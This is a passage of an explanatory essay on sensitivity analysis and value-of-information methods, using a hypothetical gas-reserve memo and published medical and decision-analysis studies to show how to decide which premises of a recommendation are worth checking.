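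The gas formula multiplies the probability by the loss avoided, so their effects interact. Cutting the probability to 0.25 lowers the net benefit by 0.45 billion, and cutting the loss avoided to 8.5 billion lowers it by 0.405 billion. Making both cuts lowers it by 0.79 billion, less than the 0.855 billion sum. The interaction is larger in the other direction. Raising the probability to 0.45 adds 1.35 billion and raising the loss avoided to 14 billion adds 1.08 billion, but doing both adds 2.97 billion, more than the 2.43 billion sum. Adding up the one-at-a-time results therefore slightly overstates the combined loss and understates the combined gain.

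The alternative is to vary all the inputs together. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each input from its range, works out the net benefit, and repeats this many thousands of times. If all values in the ranges above are equally likely and the inputs are independent, the net benefit of the reserve is negative about 29% of the time. This is the chance that buying is the wrong choice because the memo's estimates are off. The 73% chance, on the memo's own figures, that the government ends up 2 billion worse off is different, because that can happen even when buying was a sensible choice. The range of possible net benefits is also much wider than in the tornado diagram, where varying one input at a time kept the net benefit between −0.65 billion and 2.05 billion. It is −1.48 billion with every input at its worst value and 4.5 billion with every input at its best.

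Saltelli and colleagues then measure how much each input contributes to the spread, using variance, the average squared distance from the mean. An input's first-order sensitivity index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the input's true value. With the same ranges, the index is 56% for the probability of a cut-off, 36% for the loss avoided, 3% for the chance of filling the reserve and 1% for the cost. Interactions between inputs account for the rest. The tornado diagram gave the same order, so for a short formula like this one, varying the inputs together mainly adds the 29% and the wider range of outcomes. In a model with dozens of inputs, the two methods could rank the inputs differently.

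Many published papers use the simpler method of changing one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 34% used this method, while 41% varied inputs together. The rest had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. Only 7% of the models were demonstrably linear. Researchers change one input at a time partly for practical reasons. It is clear what caused the result to change, and changing many inputs at once is more likely to crash a complicated model.

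An honest joint analysis may show that a project could bring large gains or large losses, which its sponsor may not want to hear. Saltelli and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this tempts modellers to adjust the input ranges until the output looks better. If someone narrowed the range for the cut-off from 0.15–0.45 to 0.25–0.35, its bar in the tornado diagram would no longer reach zero, and the diagram would not show that the range had been changed. It makes sense to ask who chose the ranges before relying on the diagram, especially if the same AI system wrote the memo and supplied the ranges.

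### How biased must a trial be?

Medicine has the most developed version of this method. Doctors often have to choose among many treatments that no single trial has compared. Network meta-analysis combines trials that compare different pairs of treatments, so trials of drug A against drug B and of B against C also provide indirect evidence about how A compares with C. A panel can then recommend the treatment with the best estimated effect. But trials can be biased, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting, and a biased trial affects estimates elsewhere in the network.

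The usual safeguard, a rating system called GRADE, scores the evidence for each comparison as high, moderate, low or very low quality. Caldwell, Ades and colleagues instead asked how large the bias in each comparison would have to be to change the recommended treatment, and what the new recommendation would be (*A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, 2016).

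Caldwell and colleagues' first network covered 25 trials of branded weight-loss programmes, grouped into four kinds of diet plus no diet, which gives ten pairwise comparisons. On the original data, low-fat diets came out best, with 7.88 kg more weight loss after a year than no diet, compared with 7.49 kg for low-carbohydrate diets. The researchers took one comparison at a time and moved its estimate up and down in half-kilogram steps, to a maximum of 5 kg in each direction. They reran the whole analysis at every step, and used finer steps where a small change mattered.

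In six of the ten comparisons, even a 5 kg bias in either direction left low-fat diets as the recommendation. In a seventh, the recommendation changed only at 4.5 kg, a bias the researchers thought implausibly large and which fitted badly with the other evidence in the network. In the remaining three, a bias of about 1 kg was enough to change the recommendation to low-carbohydrate diets. These three comparisons affect which diet ranks first because they compare the two leading diets directly or compare one of them with a diet of moderate macronutrients. How much better the lower-ranked diets are than no diet does not affect which diet ranks first.

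The second network compared treatments to prevent hip fractures in people with osteoporosis, and had direct evidence for 16 comparisons. The original analysis favoured the drug risedronate. Caldwell and colleagues took 0.5 on the log-odds scale as the largest plausible bias, equivalent to multiplying or dividing an odds ratio by about 1.65. For six comparisons, a bias of that size or smaller would change the recommended drug. They considered this benchmark cautious, because a hip fracture is hard to misjudge and earlier research had found smaller biases for outcomes of that kind. Lowering the benchmark to 0.4 reduces the six comparisons to three, and lowering it to 0.3 leaves one.

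The quality ratings were a poor guide to which comparisons mattered:

| Network | GRADE rating | Comparisons | Recommendation changes under plausible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | Moderate | 6 | 3 |
| Weight loss | Low | 4 | 0 |
| Osteoporosis | High | 1 | 1 |
| Osteoporosis | Moderate | 9 | 2 |
| Osteoporosis | Low | 6 | 3 |

(A summary table in the paper reports seven sensitive comparisons for osteoporosis, apparently including one with a threshold of 0.9.) With only two networks and 26 comparisons, a modest relationship could easily go unnoticed. Still, a panel that looked only at low-rated evidence would have missed all three comparisons that could change the weight-loss recommendation, and the only comparison in either network with a high rating.

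Rerunning the analysis for every possible bias is slow, so Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta-analysis*, used a formula instead. It is essentially the shortcut from the gas case, dividing the gap between the recommended treatment and an alternative by how strongly one piece of evidence influences that gap. Repeating this for every alternative gives an interval within which the evidence can shift without changing the recommendation, and shows which treatment would be recommended beyond each end.

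In one of their examples, a network of six clot-dissolving treatments, shifting the log odds from a single trial by 0.01 was enough to change the recommended treatment. Some other trials could have been wrong by more than 100 on the same scale, an implausibly large error, without changing the recommendation.

Phillippo and colleagues also looked at two biases at once. One trial had compared three of the treatments, so a flaw in it could distort two estimates together. Changing the second estimate alone would make treatment 5 the best choice only if the change reached 5.28. But changing the first by 0.14 would switch the recommendation to treatment 4, and a change of just 0.02 in the second would then switch it to treatment 5. The mathematics works for any number of simultaneous biases, but nobody has a good way to draw the result for more than three.

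When many estimates share a possible flaw, it is easier to give them all the same error and look for a single threshold. Phillippo and colleagues did this for treatments of social anxiety, where trials may overstate the benefits of psychological therapy because patients know they are getting it. Of the 41 treatments in the network, the recommended one was group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with phenelzine, an antidepressant. The recommendation would change only if the trials overstated the effect of every psychological treatment by 1.54 standard deviations, which would mean that most of these therapies do harm. The same approach would suit an AI memo in which several figures come from one source. In the gas case, if a single ministry report supplied both the probability of a cut-off and the loss avoided, the government could lower both by the same percentage and would find that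 the net benefit reaches zero at about 14%.

### Weak evidence and decisive evidence

The social anxiety network comes from a guideline by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2019) use it in *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence* to show how the method can reduce a guideline panel's work. The network had direct evidence on 84 comparisons from 100 studies. Only five comparisons had thresholds below 0.8 standard deviations, a size that psychologists conventionally call large. In each of those five, a change past the threshold would make the runner-up, cognitive therapy, the recommended treatment. A panel could concentrate on these five and give the other 79 little attention.

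Their other NICE example, on preventing migraine, shows why the direction of an error matters as well as its size. The rule was to recommend any treatment that beat placebo by at least half a headache day a month and came within half a day of the best treatment. Three drugs qualified. A change of only 0.09 days a month, about two hours, in one comparison with placebo would have added a fourth option. For that to happen, the added treatment would have to work better than its trials suggested, whereas bias usually makes treatments look better than they are. Bias was therefore unlikely to change the list, although chance variation still could.

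Only two of the eleven migraine studies had estimates that might plausibly cross a threshold and remove a drug from the list. One of the two had a high risk of bias because of how patients had dropped out, and Phillippo and colleagues single it out for further investigation. A panel needs both the thresholds, to narrow down the studies, and the quality assessment, to choose which to investigate first.

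There is less evidence that guideline panels can use the method in practice. In both examples, treatments are chosen by how well they work, while the actual guidelines also took cost-effectiveness into account. Phillippo and colleagues report that they piloted the method during the development of a guideline on breathing support for premature babies, and that the panel could make the judgements the method required. Someone still has to decide how much bias is plausible, because the algebra doesn't help with that.

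Even a premise with excellent evidence in an AI memo may deserve a second look if a small error in it would change the recommendation, as with the highly rated comparison in the osteoporosis network.

A threshold doesn't measure how likely the estimate is to cross it, or how much would then be lost by making the wrong choice. The recommendation among clot-dissolving treatments could change after an error of 0.01, but this was because three of the treatments were nearly equal, and Phillippo and colleagues suggest that a panel might reasonably recommend any of the three. In the gas case, buying would be a 0.11 billion mistake if the true cut-off probability were 0.21 and a 0.65 billion mistake if it were 0.15, though both values are on the wrong side of the same threshold. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, therefore argue that a measure of sensitivity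 should answer the question "How likely and with what effect?"

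## How much is it worth to check one premise?

Checking a premise is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the government's choice. For each possible finding, the government can work out what it would do and how much it would gain over its original choice. The value of information is the average of these gains, weighted by how likely each finding is. This single number combines the likelihood and effect that Felli and Hazen asked about, and it is in the same units as the decision's outcomes.

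*The value of perfect information for the problem* (Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano, 2024) traces the idea of valuing information to a 1926 note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer gave it its modern form in 1961 by defining the expected value of perfect information as the price of that information. Ronald Howard introduced the term "clairvoyance" in *Information Value Theory* in 1966. The analyst imagines a clairvoyant who always answers truthfully and works out the highest fee worth paying for an answer.

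A standard example, first given in Raiffa and Schlaifer's book, concerns a company whose land may contain oil. In the version Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano use, the chance of oil is one in four. The company can sell the land for $90,000, or it can drill, which brings in $700,000 if there is oil and loses $100,000 if there isn't. Drilling has an expected value of 0.25 × 700,000 − 0.75 × 100,000 = $100,000, slightly more than selling brings in. A company that could ask a clairvoyant first would drill if there was oil and sell if there wasn't, for an average of 0.25 × 700,000 + 0.75 × 90,000 = $242,500. The clairvoyant's answer is therefore worth up to $142,500.

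Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano think a sensible manager would refuse to pay the clairvoyant $142,500 for a decision that comes up only once, because drilling costs $100,000 and also reveals whether there is oil. They would cap the fee at $90,000, so that selling the land always covers it. But as they acknowledge, a company that drills a dry hole loses its buyer as well as its $100,000. If the company pays the $142,500 fee, it ends up with a gain of $557,500 or a loss of $52,500, compared with a gain of $700,000 or a loss of $100,000 from drilling without the information. Both gambles average a gain of $100,000, but the one with the fee is less risky. A manager who is willing to drill without the information therefore has no good reason to call the fee excessive, though a more cautious one might turn down both gambles and sell the land for $90,000.

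### A perfect check

A perfect check tells us the truth about one premise and leaves the others as uncertain as before. If d is an option and x is the true answer about the premise, the value of the check is

E over x of [max over d of E(net benefit | d, x)] − max over d of E(net benefit | d)

Here E means an expected value, "max over d" means the highest figure among the options, and the vertical bar means "given".

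The first term is the expected net benefit if the government learns the answer before choosing. To calculate it from the inside out, we take one possible answer x and work out the expected net benefit of each option if x is true, averaging over everything we still don't know. We keep the best option's expected net benefit, repeat this for every other possible answer, and average the results, weighting each by the probability of its answer. The second term is the expected net benefit if the government chooses whichever option looks best today, without learning the answer.

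To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each premise in the gas memo has only two possible answers, which average out to the memo's figure. For the cut-off and the cost, these answers are further apart than the ends of the ranges in the tornado diagram. Without any check, buying is worth 0.7 billion and doing nothing is worth zero.

| Premise checked | Possible answers | Net benefit of buying after each answer | Average if the government picks the better option | Value of the check |
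|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cut-off | 0.1 or 0.5, equally likely | −1.1 or 2.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 | 0.55 |
| Reserve full in time | No (0.1) or yes (0.9) | −2 or 1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Loss avoided | 6 or 14 billion, equally likely | −0.38 or 1.78 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.78 = 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Cost | 2.4 or 1.6 billion, equally likely | 0.3 or 1.1 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.70 | 0 |

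The cost estimate could be off by 400 million either way, but the government would buy the reserve at either price. Learning the price early would help the finance ministry with its budget, but it wouldn't change this decision.

The second row is consistent with the tornado diagram, which suggested that the chance of filling the reserve was safe to ignore. A better estimate of that chance is worth nothing here if every plausible estimate leads to the same choice, but finding out what will actually happen can still be valuable. If an engineer can inspect the cavern and establish that it can't be full by winter, the government saves 2 billion, and on the memo's figures there is a one in ten chance of that.

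No real check is perfect, so these values are upper limits. *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2017) explains that research into a question should cost no more than the value of perfect information, which makes that value useful for ruling checks out. If perfect knowledge of the price is worth nothing, then any study of it is also worth nothing, however cheap, provided the figures in the table are right.

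### Likelihood and effect

The loss estimate would reverse the decision half the time, and the filling of the reserve only a tenth of the time. Yet the two checks are worth almost the same. The reason is the size of the mistake each one prevents:

| Premise checked | Chance that the check changes the decision | Average gain when it does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cut-off | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
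| Reserve full in time | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Loss avoided | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Cost | 0 | – | 0 |

Buying a reserve that saves only 6 billion in a cut-off is a small mistake because it nearly pays for itself, whereas buying one that never fills wastes the whole 2 billion. An official who ranked the premises by their chance of changing the decision would rank the loss estimate equal to the cut-off and well above the engineering.

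Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, criticise the usual measures of sensitivity for reflecting only how likely the decision is to change. The gain from changing it is often small, so these measures can make a decision look far more sensitive than it is. Felli and Hazen rework three published medical problems to compare the value of perfect information with measures based on probability and on entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty.

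A year later, Felli and Hazen worked through a full case from a 1987 analysis of treatments for cancer of the pyriform sinus, a part of the throat. The best treatment was surgery followed by radiation, with an expected 108 weeks of quality-adjusted survival. The original analysts had varied their inputs one or two at a time and concluded that the choice was sensitive to five of them. It seemed most sensitive to how much adding radiation to surgery improved the chance of disease-free survival.

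Felli and Hazen gave each uncertain input a probability distribution, based on the ranges and comments in the original paper, and calculated how much learning its true value would be worth. Learning any one of the five "sensitive" inputs was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The most valuable single input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival with radiation alone, which the original analysts had not picked out. Learning all the uncertain inputs together would have added 6.066 weeks, or 5.62%.

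Felli and Hazen call the smaller values marginal at best, but they rightly leave that judgment to the person deciding. An improvement of 1.2% is about nine days per patient, or nearly 25 years of life in good health over a thousand patients. Whether that justifies a study depends on what the study costs and how many people will have the disease. The change in ranking is more useful for someone with limited time, because researchers following the original analysis would have examined five other inputs before the one that mattered most. This is only one case, though, and Felli and Hazen based the distributions on their own reading of another team's paper.

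### Checks that can be wrong

The government can ask its intelligence service about the supplier, but unlike a clairvoyant, the service is sometimes wrong. Suppose the service can report whether the probability of a cut-off is 0.5 ("hostile") or 0.1 ("friendly"), and is right 80% of the time in either case.

The government should put the probability of a cut-off at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 after a "hostile" report and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 after a "friendly" one. Buying is then worth 0.42 × 9 − 2 = 1.78 billion after a "hostile" report and 0.18 × 9 − 2 = −0.38 billion after a "friendly" one, so the government would buy only after a "hostile" report. The two reports are equally likely and not buying is worth 0, so the average is 0.5 × 1.78 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.89 billion. This imperfect check is therefore worth 0.89 − 0.7 = 0.19 billion, about a third of the value of a perfect one. The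 formula is the same as before, except that x is now what the service reports rather than the truth.

The two revised probabilities, 0.42 and 0.18, average to the original 0.30. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) shows that revised probabilities must always average to the original. The government can expect to learn something without expecting to learn that the risk is lower. If it expected that, it should already have lowered its estimate.

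The value of the check falls quickly as the service becomes less reliable:

| How often the report is right | Probability of a cut-off after a "friendly" report | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 65% | 0.24 | 0 |

Below about 69%, the check is worth nothing. A "friendly" report would make a cut-off seem less likely, but the probability would stay above the threshold of 0.22, so the government would buy the reserve either way.

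The value of checking a premise is never negative as long as the government is free to ignore the result. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, points out how much the usual guarantee depends on this freedom. A minister who has announced that the intelligence service will settle the matter may no longer be free to ignore its reports. If the reports are right 60% of the time and the minister must follow them, the average result is 0.53 billion, which is 0.17 billion worse than buying without asking.

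Two checks can also be right equally often and have very different values, because their mistakes differ. Here are three services, each of which is right 80% of the time overall:

| Kind of mistake | Value of the check |
|---|---|
| Calls a friendly supplier hostile 40% of the time, never the reverse | 0.33 |
| Makes both mistakes 20% of the time | 0.19 |
| Calls a hostile supplier friendly 40% of the time, never the reverse | 0.05 |

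The government already intends to buy, so only a finding that the supplier is friendly would change its plan. If that finding is wrong, the government forgoes a purchase worth 2.5 billion. If the check wrongly finds that a friendly supplier is hostile, the government buys as it would have without the check. Before commissioning a check, it is worth asking how reliable a finding of "friendly" would be.

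Because real checks vary so much in quality, the premise with the highest value for a perfect check may not be the one to investigate. Hammitt and Shlyakhter illustrate this with dichloromethane, a solvent that manufacturers once used to decaffeinate coffee. A regulator wants to know the cancer risk, which is the product of three uncertain quantities. On current evidence the regulator should ban the solvent, because the expected risk from the substitute is lower. The table gives the value of research into each quantity, in expected cancer cases avoided per million consumers:

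| Quantity | Perfect check | Realistic research |
|---|---|---|
| How potent the solvent is as a cause of cancer | 6.4 | 0.0065 |
| How much of it is in the coffee | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| How much coffee people drink | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Potency drops from first place to last. This reversal depends on illustrative figures for research quality, and the one for potency is extreme, equivalent to a typical measurement error of a factor of ten billion. With a typical error of a factor of ten, the same formula gives potency research a value of about 5 cases per million, which would keep it comfortably in first place. Still, a premise that nobody can measure with any accuracy may deserve less effort than a less important one that an inspector can settle in a day.

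All these values assume that people make good use of what they learn. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) analyses an experiment in which an AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available for the task, but people who could see those predictions made decisions that captured only about 30%. A government that pays for a good report and then partly ignores it will get less than the calculated value.

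### The cost of checking and waiting

To decide whether a check is worthwhile, we subtract its cost from its value. Health economists call the result the expected net benefit of sampling. *Value of information analytical methods* (Rothery, Strong and Koffijberg, 2020) explains how to compute it and three other measures. The cost includes delay as well as staff and travel. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, a study of whether women need a bladder test before an operation, counts the opportunity cost of putting off a recommendation while researchers collect more data.

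In the gas case, nearly all the cost of checking comes from delay. A team of analysts might cost a few million, which is trivial next to 0.19 billion. But suppose the intelligence service needs two months, and starting two months later lowers the chance of filling the reserve from 0.9 to 0.8. After a "hostile" report, buying is now worth 0.42 × 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 1.36 billion. After a "friendly" report, the government does nothing. The average is 0.68 billion, slightly less than the 0.70 billion from buying today, so the government should buy at once even if the report is free. If the service were always right, waiting would bring an average of 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 2) = 1 billion, which is more than buying today would bring.

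Drug regulators and insurers face the same choice when a trial is still running. They can decide using early survival data or wait for more. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (Vervaart) provides a method and computer code for comparing these options.

Some information is useful for more than one decision. Health economists usually calculate the value of information per patient and then multiply it by the number of patients the decision will affect, as Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues (2007) describe in *Calculating Partial Expected Value Of Perfect Information Via Monte-Carlo Sampling Algorithms*. A better understanding of the gas supplier might also help the government decide on pipelines and trade policy, which would justify spending more on it than the reserve decision alone would.

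### Larger models

A pocket calculator is enough for the gas memo, because each value in the table comes from changing one premise while holding the other three at their averages. This shortcut is exact when the premises are independent and the formula only multiplies and adds them, but Brennan and colleagues show that even modest correlation between premises or curvature in the formula can make it substantially wrong.

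Correlation between premises matters because checking one can change our estimate of another. Suppose a hostile supplier would also hold back gas beforehand, so that the chance of filling the reserve is 0.8 with a hostile supplier (where the probability of a cut-off is 0.5) and 1 with a friendly one (where it is 0.1). The average chance is still 0.9, but buying is now worth 2 billion with a hostile supplier and −1 billion with a friendly one, for an average of 0.5 billion. A perfect check on the supplier is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 billion, compared with 0.55 billion from the shortcut. The shortcut therefore overstates the value of both the check and the purchase.

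For a model with many inputs, the general method is a simulation with one loop inside another. The outer loop sets the premise we might check to one possible true value. The inner loop keeps that value fixed, draws many random values for all the other inputs, and calculates each option's average net benefit. The simulation records the highest of these averages, then repeats the process with another value for the premise. At the end, it averages the recorded figures and subtracts the net benefit of the option that looks best without checking. With 1,000 rounds of each loop, this takes a million runs of the model for one premise.

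Cutting the inner loop short saves time but introduces a bias. Brennan and colleagues explain that averages from small samples are partly luck, so the option with the highest average tends to be the one that got the luckiest sample. A worthless check can then appear to have value, because random noise makes the best option seem to change from one round to the next.

Faster methods reuse a single set of simulations that the analyst has usually run already. Heath and colleagues review several and prefer one based on regression, which fits a curve through scattered points. It works like this:

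1. Draw several thousand random sets of inputs and record the net benefit of every option for each set.
2. For each option, plot net benefit against the premise of interest and fit a smooth curve. The curve estimates the option's average net benefit at each value of the premise, and so replaces the inner loop.
3. At each simulated value of the premise, take the height of the highest curve, and average these heights.
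4. Subtract the average height of the curve for the option that is best overall.

If the curves for two options never cross, the same option is best everywhere and the check is worth nothing. The method also works when the premise is correlated with other inputs, but it is harder to use for the value of checking many inputs together, because the curve becomes a surface in many dimensions. *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information* (Strong, Brennan and Oakley, 2013) extended the regression approach to imperfect checks, where the older method needs even more runs. Researchers are still developing faster methods. *Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature* (2025), for example, presents a method that carefully weights the sampled points, and uses the value of a perfect check as a test problem.

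Computing time is therefore no longer much of a reason to skip value-of-information calculations. The Dutch National Health Care Institute, in its 2024 guidelines, became the first agency of its kind in the world to require them, according to *Value of Information Analysis*, an explainer from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics. A harder problem, also described in the explainer, is that nobody has a clear rule for how high the value of information must be before a decision should wait.

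### Dependence on the stated probabilities

The value of a check depends on what the government believes before making it, and those beliefs may be poor. All the rows below describe the same premise with the same average of 0.30, and in every case the recommendation is to buy at a net benefit of 0.7 billion:

| Belief about the probability of a cut-off | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or 0.35, equally likely | 0 |
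| Anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45, equally likely | 0.08 |
| 0.2 or 0.4, equally likely | 0.10 |
| 0.1 or 0.5, equally likely | 0.55 |
| 0 or 0.6, equally likely | 1.00 |

An expert who is too sure of an estimate will conclude that it needs no checking. Such overconfidence is common. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite studies in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true figure, but 20% to 45% of the true figures fell outside them.

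Hammitt and Shlyakhter tested how much this can matter, using 382 forecasts of American energy use in 1990, made between 1983 and 1987, each with a low and a high figure. Given the errors that actually occurred, they found that perfect information was worth 668 times as much as the forecasters' own ranges implied. Without the 67 worst forecasts, it was still worth about 15 times as much. They measured the harm from an error by its square, which gives the largest errors much more weight, so the factor of 668 is not a reliable guide to other decisions. The direction of the bias is more likely to carry over. When the net benefit of each option rises or falls at a steady rate with the uncertain quantity, as in the gas case, too narrow a range can only make a check look less valuable.

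In other decisions the bias can go the opposite way. Some options pay off only if a quantity falls within a narrow band. Wider uncertainty makes that outcome less likely, so a check is less likely to show that the government should choose such an option after all. An overconfident analyst may therefore pay too much for the check.

Sometimes several sets of probabilities are equally defensible. Iskandar works through a model of a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. There are three ways to summarise the evidence on the treatment's effect and two sources for each of two risks, which gives twelve combinations. Under Iskandar's reference combination, the treatment is the better choice and resolving all the uncertainty would be worth £329 per patient. Across all twelve, that value ranges from £84 to £349, and it reaches £514 if mixtures of the combinations are allowed. The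 treatment is the better choice under only some of the combinations.

Iskandar suggests comparing the whole range with the cost of the research. Research is worthwhile under all of these assumptions if it costs £50 per patient and under none of them if it costs £800. At £250 the answer depends on which evidence one trusts, and reporting only the £329 figure would hide that. A government could do the same with two or three versions of its beliefs about the gas supplier. It would often find that its uncertainty about the value of a check doesn't affect whether the check is worth making.

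An AI recommendation can change the beliefs from which these calculations start. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse a decision-maker who first receives advice from an AI system and then decides how much to pay for further information. They prove that accurate advice improves the final decision or at least does no harm when the question has only two possible answers, such as whether a supplier is hostile or friendly. With three or more possible answers, accurate advice can make the final decision worse on average.

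Chen and colleagues give the example of a patient who may have a mild condition that treatment helps a little, a severe one that it helps a lot, or a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have been worth doing without the advice. Chen and colleagues count only the quality of the final decision and leave out the effort the doctor saves, so skipping the tests may be sensible for the doctor but worse for the patient. They show mathematically that this can happen, but don't estimate how often it does. Still, the result gives a leader some reason to write down, before reading the AI system's memo, which checks seem worth making.

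### Dependence on the options

A check can only help the government choose among the options on its list. So far the list has held two, buying the reserve and doing nothing. Now add the earlier scheme that pays factories a fixed 1 billion to burn less gas, which has a net benefit of 0.5 billion. Suppose also that errors in the reserve's figures don't affect the factory scheme. The values of the four perfect checks become:

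| Premise checked | Buy or do nothing | Factory scheme added |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cut-off | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Reserve full in time | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Loss avoided by the reserve | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Cost of the reserve | 0 | 0.10 |

The recommendation is the same as before, but the government now has a better alternative than doing nothing, so finding a fault in the reserve is worth more. Checking the loss estimate is now clearly worth more than checking the engineering. Even the price is worth checking, because at 2.4 billion the reserve is a worse deal than the factories.

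A new option can also make a check less valuable. Suppose the factories agree to be paid 2 billion only if a cut-off happens, in which case they would save the country 6 billion. This deal is worth 2 billion if the probability of a cut-off is 0.5 and 0.4 billion if it is 0.1, an average of 1.2 billion. It beats buying the reserve, and it does fairly well whether the supplier is hostile or friendly. A perfect check on the supplier would raise the average to 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.45 billion, so the value of the check falls from 0.55 billion to 0.25 billion.

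Similarly, in the coffee regulator's case, Hammitt and Shlyakhter calculate that if the substitute for the solvent were ten times safer, the value of learning the solvent's true risk would drop from 6.8 cases per million to 0.49. Banning the solvent would then almost certainly be right, so the regulator could spend the research money on something else.

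## How should a limited budget be divided among several checks?

A perfect check on the cut-off is worth 0.55 billion and one on the filling of the reserve is worth 0.20 billion, so it is tempting to say that both together are worth 0.75 billion. In fact they are worth 0.65 billion. With both answers in hand, the government faces one of four situations (amounts in billions):

| Probability of a cut-off | Reserve full in time | Chance of this case | Net benefit of buying | Better option |
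|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.45 | 3 | Buy |
| 0.5 | No | 0.05 | −2 | Do nothing |
| 0.1 | Yes | 0.45 | −1 | Do nothing |
| 0.1 | No | 0.05 | −2 | Do nothing |

The government buys only in the top row and gains an average of 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 billion, which is 0.65 billion more than it gets from buying without any check. In the bottom row, either check alone would have stopped the purchase, saving an average of 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 billion. Adding the values of the two single checks counts that saving twice, so the sum is 0.10 billion more than the value of doing both.

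Knowing all four premises is also worth 0.65 billion. Buying is worthwhile if the supplier is hostile and the reserve is full, even with the smaller loss avoided and the higher price (0.5 × 6 − 2.4 = 0.6). It is not worthwhile if the supplier is friendly, even with the larger loss avoided and the lower price (0.1 × 14 − 1.6 = −0.2). So once the government knows the probability of a cut-off, checking the loss estimate is worth nothing, although that check is worth 0.19 billion on its own.

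Checks can also be worth more together than apart. A report on the supplier from a service that is right 65% of the time is worth nothing by itself. Suppose two such services report and their mistakes are independent. If both call the supplier friendly, the probability of a cut-off falls to 0.19, and buying would lose 0.29 billion. This happens 27% of the time, so the two reports together are worth about 0.08 billion.

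*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives a simpler example. Someone must label an object as one of two equally likely types, gaining 1 for a correct label and losing 3 for a wrong one, or can decline and get 0. One test that is right 75% of the time doesn't help, since following it gains 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 on average. But when two such independent tests agree, they are wrong only one time in ten. Running both, and declining when they disagree, gains 0.375 on average.

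### Ten days or eight

People who know the subject are scarce. Suppose the four checks need these amounts of their time:

| Premise checked | Analyst-days | Value alone (billions) | Value per day (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cut-off | 8 | 0.55 | 69 |
| Reserve full in time | 2 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Loss avoided | 5 | 0.19 | 38 |
| Cost | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ten days are enough for the cut-off and the filling, which give the full 0.65 billion. The other two checks would add nothing.

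With eight days, the choice is harder. The cut-off check alone would use all eight days and be worth 0.55 billion, but a natural method, which computer scientists call greedy selection, does not select it. The method is to take the check with the highest value per day that fits in the time left, recalculate what the others would add, and repeat until the time runs out. Here that means taking the filling check first, which leaves six days, too few for the cut-off check. The loss estimate and then the price use up those six days, and the three checks together are worth about 0.34 billion.

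Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible value if every check has diminishing returns, meaning that it never adds more when we already know more. Value of information lacks this property, as Krause and Guestrin show with their pair of tests. The classic guarantee also covers only checks of equal cost, according to their *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012).

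The gas case meets neither condition. The checks take from one to eight days, and this difference caused the poor result here because the quick filling check used up time needed to check the cut-off. Returns also don't always diminish. The price check is worth nothing alone or after the filling check, but it adds 0.045 billion once the government knows both the filling and the loss. If the reserve will be full and saves only 6 billion in a cut-off, its expected saving is 1.8 billion, which would justify a price of 1.6 billion but not 2.4 billion.

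A simple precaution is to compare the greedy selection with the most valuable single check that fits the budget, and take the better of the two. This gives the right answer when the budget is eight days. With four premises, it is just as easy to work out the value of all 16 combinations. Ten premises have 1,024 combinations, which a short program can handle, but forty have more than a trillion. The government could shorten the list first, though dropping every premise with no value on its own would occasionally remove one that is valuable in combination with others, such as the price.

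Another popular shortcut ranks a premise by how likely it is to be wrong multiplied by how many other claims use it. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, tested this on databases of facts that language models had extracted from documents. A person or place can appear in many facts, so correcting one entry may repair several of them, but any fact with a second mistake stays wrong. An entry with a 40% chance of being a fact's only error is therefore a better use of time than one with a 60% chance of being wrong that is always accompanied by another error. In tests on new documents, the shortcut left 4 to 5 percentage points more of the errors in place than a plan that took account of which corrections would complete a repair. A simpler version of that plan, which treated the errors as independent, did about as well, so a spreadsheet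 may be enough.

### Checking in sequence

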